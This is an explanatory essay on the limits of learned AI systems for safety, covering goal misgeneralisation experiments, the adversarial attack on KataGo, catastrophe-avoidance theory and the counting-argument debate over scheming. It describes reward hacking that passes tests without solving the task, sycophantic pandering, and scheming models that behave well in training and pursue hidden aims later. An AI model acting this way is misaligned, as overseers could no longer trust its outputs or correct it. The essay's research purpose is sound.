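# The limits of learning for AI safety, and when to rely on designed systems

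## What separates a learned system from a designed one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be learned, designed, or a mixture of the two. A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the system does well on its examples or its score. A designed system's behaviour follows from rules, algorithms or structure that people wrote and can analyse. The AI behind current chatbots and image generators is mostly learned. It uses deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way for models to pick up tasks from data without hand-written instructions. A chatbot's rule for choosing its next word therefore comes from training, and people cannot simply read it off the parameters.

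Safety researchers care about the difference because it affects what people can know in advance about a system's behavior. An engineer can often work out what a designed system will do in a new situation. Confidence in a learned system comes mostly from having watched it, and the system may eventually meet a situation in which nobody has watched it. This risk is tolerable when a mistake would mean a lost game or a silly answer, but much less so when it could mean a catastrophe, an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once.

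### Training by reward

Much of the debate concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them. The system learns a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. In modern systems, a neural network computes this mapping. The network consists of many simple arithmetic units, and its parameters set the strength of the connections between them.

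Training runs in a loop. The policy acts for an episode, such as one game or one attempt at a task, and the episode receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the parameters slightly, so that actions that led to high scores become more likely in similar situations and actions that led to low scores become less likely. In a board game, the rules determine the score. For chatbots, Bengio and colleagues describe rewards that come from human ratings and, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

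No one writes a goal into the system. The training loop makes some behaviours more frequent and others rarer in the situations that happen to arise. What the policy does in other situations depends on its generalisation, which is how behaviour learned on some inputs carries over to others.

A policy nearly always has to generalise to situations it did not see in training. The board game Go has roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or just under three billion samples. After the opening, almost every position in a real game is therefore new to the program, yet it still plays superbly. Learned systems are useful only because generalisation mostly works.

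A learned system can also fail, and a good training score is not enough to tell whether it will. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters may both do well on the training data yet lead the network to act differently on other data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

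The danger grows with distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. For example, a delivery robot might learn to walk in summer and then have to work on ice. Sometimes the agent causes the shift itself, because its actions change the world it acts in.

### A designed system

A classic route planner is an example of a designed system. It works on a map of junctions and roads, where each road has a travel time. Starting at the origin, it repeatedly picks the junction with the smallest total time among those whose times are not yet final, makes that time final, and updates the times of the neighbouring junctions. No road takes less than zero time, so no later detour can improve on a final time. The planner therefore returns the fastest route on the map.

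This argument holds for every map of that kind, including maps the author never tried. The proof therefore covers new situations, whereas a learned system has to rely on generalisation to handle them. When the planner sends a driver into a closed street, the author can trace the error to the map, which lacked the closure. The guarantee applies only to the map, so somebody has to keep the map accurate.

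Guarantees of this sort are common in engineering. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that control theory lets engineers build aircraft and cars with an extremely low, validated chance of failure, and that modern machine learning has no comparable method.

A designed system can be complex and powerful. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, a chess program that played far above human level. Stockfish turned each position into a list of handcrafted features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It scored the position by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, and it searched tens of millions of positions a second to find the best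 line of play. Some of the weights were tuned automatically, so the boundary between learned and designed is a little blurred even here. But a person had chosen and named every feature, so a programmer could look up how much each one contributed to Stockfish's score for a position.

### Most real systems are mixtures

AlphaZero swapped Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation for a learned one and kept a search that people wrote. Its neural network takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. A procedure named Monte Carlo tree search then uses these numbers to look ahead. From each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

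$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found for the move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried a move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves the network rates as more probable, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

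Training joins the two parts. *Learning to Play* (2026) sets out the loop for Go: the network starts from random parameters, the program plays itself with the search choosing the moves, and when both sides pass, the rules score the game $z$ as $+1$ or $-1$. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities the search produced. The third keeps the parameters small, which guards against fitting the training games too closely (its $c$ is a different constant).

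Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, which mixes learned and designed parts, beat the more thoroughly designed Stockfish without losing any of their 100 games. It searched 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also learned three games with one algorithm, whereas older programs took a great deal of human work to adapt to a new game. These results are the standing argument for learning, and anyone who proposes using less of it has to address them.

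The drawback is that the written part now depends on learned numbers. Anyone can analyse the search formula, but the network supplies $P$ and the values behind $Q$, so the program can overlook a good move for a long time even when the formula works exactly as intended. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.001 to the one move that saves the game, while a losing move looks decent, with an average value of 0.5. With $c = 1$, and with an untried move's value counted as zero, the search needs about 250,000 tries before it first looks at the saving move.

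Chatbots also combine learned and designed parts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, in which developers combine several models with an interface, web access and content processing. Such systems may also contain filters that block harmful content, and "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan and use tools. Some of these components are ordinary designed software, but a filter may itself be a learned model, so a component's name does not always show whether it is learned or designed.

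### Three questions about a trained system

People who argue over whether a learned system is safe often run three questions together.

*Is the reward correct?* A correct reward scores every behaviour it is shown as the designers would if they had full information. If the designers want a program that wins at Go, a reward for winning under the rules is about as close to correct as a reward gets in practice. Rewards for open-ended work are usually further off, and a flawed reward leads to reward hacking, where the system scores well by exploiting the flaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the intended problems. It also gives a milder example, a chatbot that learns to pander to its users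 because its training rewarded their approval.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will behave well in situations the reward never scored during training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much like AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. It steers the game towards an unusual ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then lets it capture. More search helped only partly, and KataGo still lost 72% of the games with ten million search steps per move.

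The experiment shows that a system trained with a correct reward can play far above human level on average, as KataGo does, and still fail badly in positions that self-play rarely or never produced. The adversary's win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo blunders against ordinary opponents, because the adversary could query KataGo's network as often as it liked and searched for weak spots.

KataGo's blunder was a lapse in competence, but a policy can also competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. A system can have both a flawed reward and goal misgeneralisation, but the two need different remedies. The coin agent's reward was already correct,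 so improving it would not have helped.

We may lack the evidence to establish that a policy behaves well, even if it would in fact never fail. KataGo still had its weakness after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training (days of work for one graphics processor), and its strong play did not reveal it. KataGo's developer then added positions of the kind that exposed the weakness to the training, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that newly trained adversaries still beat the improved versions.

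Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, in a post that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Specification concerns what the designers ask for, and robustness concerns whether the system keeps to it in unfamiliar conditions. "Assurance" has no single meaning. CSET uses it for making a system that its operators can readily analyse and understand, while the 2026 Singapore agenda uses it for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected. Engineers also distinguish validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"), as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts it. A reward function can fail validation even when the training on it goes perfectly.

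### Ways to rely less on learning

Someone who doubts that training alone can settle all this has several options, which differ in how much learning they leave in place.

The most radical approach is to replace learning by building a capable AI out of parts that people understand, as Stockfish's developers did for chess. This would be hard to extend to broader tasks. Chess has fixed rules and centuries of written expertise, but it is far from obvious what the handcrafted features would be for running a company or doing biology.

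A more modest option is to keep the learned component and limit what it can do. A shield, for example, is a designed component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. Wang and colleagues built something similar. Their first adversary had beaten KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. They added a hard-coded rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome. The rule stopped this attack and weakened KataGo only slightly, with the restricted version winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted one. They then trained a new adversary against the restricted version. When the restricted KataGo played without search, this adversary won all 1,048 test games by using the ring-shaped group, which the rule did not cover.

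Others want to prove properties of a system's outputs, regardless of how it works inside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the modelled effects against the specification. The proof holds for the world model, much as the route planner's guarantee holds for its map, so its reliability in practice depends largely on who or what supplies the model.

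The remaining option still relies on learning but changes who supervises it. Amplification makes a stronger decision-maker by letting a weaker but trusted one, such as a person, split up a task and consult many copies of a model. The hope is that together they can judge work that the trusted decision-maker could not judge alone, and so oversee the training of a more capable model.

The dispute behind these options developed in the 2010s. Some researchers wanted to make learning safe, including Paul Christiano, whose agenda included amplification. Others, many of them around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted another foundation. In his reply to a critical post, *Current thoughts on Paul Christono’s research agenda*, Christiano defended starting with learning. He argued that it was already the dominant component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than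 the other techniques under discussion.

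## Why does a correct reward not ensure safe behaviour?

A policy trained on a correct reward can still be dangerous, because the reward changes the policy only through the episodes sampled in training. Many policies would behave identically in all those episodes and earn identical scores, yet some of them would behave disastrously in other episodes. Since the scores match, whether training produces a safe policy or a dangerous one depends on inductive biases and chance.

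Suppose a company trains a controller for an infusion pump, the bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. One episode is one treatment, and a panel of doctors with full information scores every dose correctly. Policies A and B choose the same doses except when a certain combination of sensor readings, the trigger, appears. The trigger occurs in one treatment out of ten million. When it does, policy A lowers the dose and policy B delivers a lethal one.

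The chance that a million training episodes contain no trigger at all is

$$(1-10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

So in about nine training runs out of ten, A and B would get the same score in every episode. Hospitals then use the pump a billion times. The expected number of triggers is $10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 100$, and if training produced policy B, each trigger will kill a patient. The company would need about 30 million training episodes for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and one bad score among 30 million might not change the policy enough to prevent these deaths.

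This calculation favours the company because it assumes the trigger is as common in training as in use. Under distribution shift, the trigger may be rarer in training or missing from it. If the readings come from a sensor that goes on sale a year after training, no number of training episodes will include them. A policy that could distinguish training from real use would be a particularly bad case, since it could behave well throughout training and differently afterwards.

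### Clean records and large penalties

Testing the finished policy runs into the same arithmetic. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ per trial and gets through $n$ independent trials without failing. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

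After a million treatments without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 deaths in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one expected death in a billion uses, it would have to run three billion trials without a failure, which is more than the number of uses it wants to make safe. The bound also applies only if the trials come from the same distribution as real use, and only to the policy that was tested. If the company retrains the pump, it has to run the trials again.

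Increasing the penalty for a catastrophe has no effect on training runs in which the catastrophe never occurs. Suppose a lethal dose receives a reward of minus one billion instead of minus one. If the trigger has probability $q$ and the penalty is $C$, policy B's expected reward per episode falls by $qC$, which here is 100 and would outweigh any ordinary difference in dosing. But the training algorithm uses an average over the episodes it has sampled, and in nine runs out of ten $C$ does not appear in that average, so the updates are identical whether the penalty is one or one billion.

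*Online Learning 2*, a post developing an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, analyses this problem for a learner that has to find the best of several options by trying them. The payoff of each option includes a penalty for catastrophic risk, which grows as the designers' tolerance for risk shrinks. This gives payoffs an enormous range, so a standard algorithm needs a very large number of trials. The post proposes sampling from a guess about where the risky inputs lie. The number of trials then depends on how good the guess is rather than on how rare catastrophes are. If the pump's engineers guessed well enough to put the trigger into one simulated treatment in a hundred, 300 simulated treatments would give them a 95% chance of including it at least once.

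The guess must give some minimum weight to the dangerous inputs of every option under consideration, which the post concedes may be very difficult. The learner must also be able to cause catastrophes harmlessly during training, for example in a simulation that it cannot escape.

### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano proposed a more general model of the problem, called learning with catastrophes. An agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. The model adds an oracle that can judge whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a human quality analyst. The transcripts it judges don't have to come from real episodes, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

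The oracle should flag a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that the designers could reasonably expect it to handle them. Nobody has time to consult the oracle during a real episode, and one catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure.

The model measures a learner's performance by its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no such failure occurs. It assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does, and the learner should earn about as much as the best of those policies in a given class. Safety here is a worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds in every situation of a stated class. Reinforcement learning usually aims at an average-case guarantee, a bound on mean performance over a distribution of situations. In a second version, the learner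 first gets a large batch of training episodes in which catastrophes are not penalised, and only its later behaviour counts.

If the designers have unlimited access to the oracle, they can use a simple solution that Christiano described as hardening the learner. Before each real episode, they run the agent in every possible environment and look for a catastrophic transcript. If they find one, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. The real episode starts only when a search finds no catastrophic transcript.

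This loop must end if the agent is a competent learner. The agent trains on each catastrophic transcript as a mistake, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes before it learns a catastrophe-free policy. The number of corrections is at most the time it takes to learn the best such policy, plus the number of real episodes. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is, because an exhaustive search finds a one-in-ten-million case as surely as a common one.

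Searching every possible history for bad cases is impractical. An environment can respond to each action in several ways, so the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. With ten possible observations per step, an episode of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ observation sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years, and it would have to repeat the search after every correction. Adversarial training, in which a second model searches for bad cases, is a practical substitute, but it doesn't guarantee that every bad case will be found.

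The oracle can also be hard to supply. A doctor can recognise a lethal dose, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. Christiano therefore wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

A commenter on the proposal questioned the assumption that catastrophe-free policies exist. If the environment can do anything a computer could do, and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would flag, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, no dosing policy can save a patient whose heart stops for an unrelated reason. The model therefore has to restrict the environments or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the results. Christiano's conditions on the oracle already favour judging decisions, but, as the commenter pointed out, this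 narrows the aim from preventing all catastrophes to preventing those the agent could have foreseen. That is probably the better aim, because an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort on precautions and neglect its job.

### When a correct reward is enough

Unsampled situations matter much less when mistakes do little harm and people can correct them. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a low-stakes setting in which a correct reward is nearly enough on its own. People in this setting care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A film recommender comes close to this. The infusion pump is high-stakes because a single decision can do serious, lasting harm.

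A correct reward can improve behaviour during use only if training continues. When new kinds of input arrive, the system may behave badly for a while, but the new situations become training data, the reward scores them and the policy adapts. The designers then do not have to anticipate difficult cases, because they can train on the ones that arise.

The formal version uses $U_t(y)$, the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned model (one that does what its designers want) at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and let $k$ be the number of steps before new data can affect the model's decisions. The low-stakes goal is to finish $T$ decisions with a total utility within

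$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would have achieved. The notation means that the gap grows no faster than a constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and a constant of 1, the gap is at most 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is at most 100,000, or 0.001 per decision. But if $\rho$ is as large as everything at stake, one error can lose it all, and the bound is empty.

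Christiano's argument for the bound starts from the definition of $U_t$, which assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on. The total loss is therefore the sum of one term per step, $U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)$, where $y^*_t$ is the aligned model's output and $y_t$ the actual one. Training on a correct reward optimises these terms directly. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps on sampled data, when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

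Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because he thinks that where SGD fails to find the best parameters, the failure should hurt the aligned and unaligned models alike. He calls this argument heuristic and says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

The low-stakes assumption is strong because it requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly, or to seize resources from people before retraining has changed their behaviour. Even if each decision is low-stakes, the overall outcome can still be bad. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, yet things still deteriorate because people cannot understand the steps. The reward in that world is no longer correct, since people cannot reliably score what they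 do not understand. Continued training deals with situations that earlier training did not sample, but the designers must still score each new situation correctly.

### Does training favour the safe policies?

The argument from unsampled situations shows that, in a high-stakes setting, a dangerous policy can have a perfect training record, but not that training is likely to produce one. Arguing that it is likely by counting the policies that fit the training data requires assuming that training picks among them at random. Suppose 20 rare situations never came up in training, and each has one safe and one unsafe response. About a million combinations of responses ($2^{20}$) fit the training data equally well, and only one of them is safe throughout. If training picked a combination at random, the chance of getting a safe policy would be about one in a million.

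AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses one such argument in a report on scheming, which is behaving well in training in order to pursue hidden aims later. According to the argument, very many goals would lead an AI to scheme and thereby earn a high reward, while an AI that earns a high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. The argument concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

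Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would rule out things neural networks plainly do. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions fail on the remaining problems, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to fail too, but such networks generalise to problems they have not seen.

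Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on test data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many bad networks lay nearby in parameter space. Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome, and that nothing justifies the principle here. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

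Several people replied that networks generalise for reasons that do not make them safe. In the discussion below the essay, one person suggested counting parameter settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves many parameters free to take any value, so a great many settings implement it. Counting settings therefore gives a reason to expect good generalisation, which counting functions does not. But it does not single out the goal the designers intended, because an unintended goal may be just as simple. For example, "run to the end of the level" is no more complicated than "get the coin".

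Carlsmith answered that the evidence about generalisation doesn't bear on scheming without a further step. Even if SGD favours policies that behave consistently on training and test data, a schemer could be such a policy, since it pursues the same hidden goal on both. Good test scores would not be evidence against scheming either, because giving right answers when tested is part of the scheme. Another commenter made a similar point but granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming.

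*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position in between, using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The word "random" does not specify which method to use. Similarly, the share of policies that are safe depends on whether one counts goals, functions or parameter settings, and none of these counts describes how training selects a network.

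The post's author accepts that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from the real training process. One critic responded that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any way of counting. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could build a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty.

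Belrose and Pope seem right that a count alone does not give a probability of disaster. However, their evidence about generalisation concerns errors that are much more common than the ones at issue. A network with 98.5% test accuracy is wrong 15 times in a thousand, and even a perfect score on 10,000 test cases would only put an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The pump's trigger appears once in ten million treatments. KataGo generalised well enough to play far above human level and still misplayed the ring-shaped groups. A bias towards simple patterns gives good reason to expect decent average behaviour, and it may make policies like B uncommon, but we cannot work out how uncommon from these experiments.

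### Learners that ask for help

Perhaps a learner could notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask someone before acting. Theorists have proved guarantees for such learners, but some of the assumptions behind these proofs are much more realistic than others.

Online learning, where a system learns while it acts, usually aims to shrink the average loss per step towards zero. This goal is far too weak to prevent catastrophes. A learner that makes 1,000 risky mistakes in a million steps has a very low average loss, but if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

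Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of avoiding it altogether. At every step the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what the mentor's own policy would do. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ by taking action $y$ on input $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The learner's regret after $T$ steps is

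$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero as $T$ grows. The learner never observes the chances $\mu_t$, so it must rely only on the mentor's answers.

To draw conclusions about inputs on which it did not ask, the learner needs some connection between one input and another. The paper assumes what it calls local generalisation:

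$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the learner faces $x$ and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, it is almost as safe as if it had the mentor's answer for $x$. The difference in safety is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even with this assumption, any learner that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, including when the mentor would always avoid one. The positive theorem also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, and that the learner know which class it is.

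Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition. The first requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. Even simple classes fail this requirement. Rules of the form "act if the reading exceeds a threshold" have an infinite Littlestone dimension when the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1. The second version requires only a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can give every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. However, it restricts the adversary to choosing the distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution must not concentrate too heavily on any small region. Under either version, a single algorithm makes both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

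So adding catastrophic risk does not make a learnable policy class unlearnable, as long as the learner has a mentor and local generalisation holds. This is a surprisingly good result, but a real system may not meet its conditions. If a small change in the pump's readings can make a safe dose lethal, $L$ is large. Once $L$ times the distance exceeds 1, the local generalisation assumption rules nothing out, because chances lie between 0 and 1 anyway. A doctor's judgement may not belong to any class engineers could write down in advance. The theorem also compares the learner with the mentor, so it does not protect against the mentor's errors. And it requires a mentor who can answer in time, which Christiano's model ruled out during real episodes.

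Earlier work, including a 2020 paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, combined Bayesian inference with asking for help. Such a learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how its world works and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner must give some initial probability to the true hypothesis or a close approximation, and that the updates must be feasible to compute. A finite list of candidate worlds would satisfy both requirements, but it is unrealistic in many applications.

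*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops an idealised Bayesian agent of this kind, which no computer can run exactly. It modifies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises expected reward. An internal trigger hands control to a mentor policy, which can redirect the agent or shut it down. Raising one parameter makes the agent more conservative. The safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, even though each takes over a situation that other policies have shaped. If the original agent has already built a successor, a mentor that overrides the original may be unable to stop the successor.

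*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act. Abstaining gives a reward of exactly zero, while acting gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. If the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, a pessimistic learner, which abstains when it has little evidence, has average regret that goes to zero. If every input is far from familiar ones, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting would be rewarded, and no algorithm can bring average regret to zero.

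The bound on regret also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two sensor readings and $10^{20}$ for twenty, so a learner that needs evidence from each cell soon runs out of data. Plaut therefore describes the result as most meaningful in low dimensions. The result also requires that abstaining be harmless, which is not true for a pump that keeps a patient alive.

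All these results need some account of what a catastrophe is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer one that comes in degrees. They compare the expected value $V$ that an agent achieves with two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world whose state is random at every step. Performance is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

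$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 1$ the agent has undone all the benefits of past and continuing human activity.

The definition is intended for agents with misaligned objectives, and it suits rare triggers poorly because $V$ is an average over everything that might happen. In the paper's simplest example, an agent on a grid, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0. If an agent there normally achieved 8.8 but had a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving 0, its expected value would be just below 8.8, so its performance would not count as catastrophic to any degree. It would have to fail about 11% of the time before its expected value fell to the baseline of 7.8. Marklund and colleagues provide a scale for how bad an outcome is, but no theorem on how a learner can avoid it. For the pump, we still need to bound the probability of even one lethal dose.

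## What happens in experiments when the reward is correct?

The infusion pump is an invented case, but researchers have reproduced the same problem in small experiments. They train a system on a clearly correct reward, such as points for picking up a coin, then change the surroundings and watch what the system does. Most of these experiments use simple video games, because they let researchers control exactly which situations training covers.

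### Early demonstrations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first published demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known is the coin agent, which was trained on CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin.

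The agent may not have ignored the coin altogether, because it missed the coin less often than would an agent that could not see it and only bumped into it by chance. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, keys and chests, an agent moves through a maze collecting keys and uses up one key to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and the agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

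A third game shows that a correct reward may fit more than one goal. The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward was equally correct for both goals.

Langosco and colleagues spoke of goal misgeneralisation when an agent earns little reward in a new setting but its behaviour still looks directed at some goal. Shah and colleagues added a condition about what the model is able to do. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test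 setting,

- the model is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything, but it does exclude systems that simply break. In one of the team's examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could see the penalties it was collecting. This example is somewhat stronger evidence because the researchers found the behaviour in an existing agent and did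 not design the game to produce it.

Shah and colleagues also built a game with no division between training and use. An agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left and very slowly when none are. The best long-run policy leaves some standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fit both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game. Reward then stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned restraint. In a version where trees could not return from zero, the loss was permanent. Continued training repaired the policy only where the mistake was reversible, the condition Christiano's low-stakes setting assumes.

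The team's language-model example used no reward. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it often asked an unnecessary question first, as though the task were to question the user at least once. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and then answered 8.

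Other attempts with language models failed. The team suspected that a model summarising news articles might learn that summaries should state facts about the world, and would then make up facts when summarising essays that had none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but one of the researchers recalled that its behaviour looked odd rather than like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The researchers also had to adjust some of the games. In one, the agent was supposed to collect shields against monsters, but it learned to run away instead, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The published examples therefore come from a larger number of attempts, some of which failed, and the success rate of those attempts is weak evidence of how often the problem arises when nobody is trying to produce it.

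### How much variety does training need?

More varied training often removes the problem, and sometimes a little variety is enough. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere. In the monster game, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

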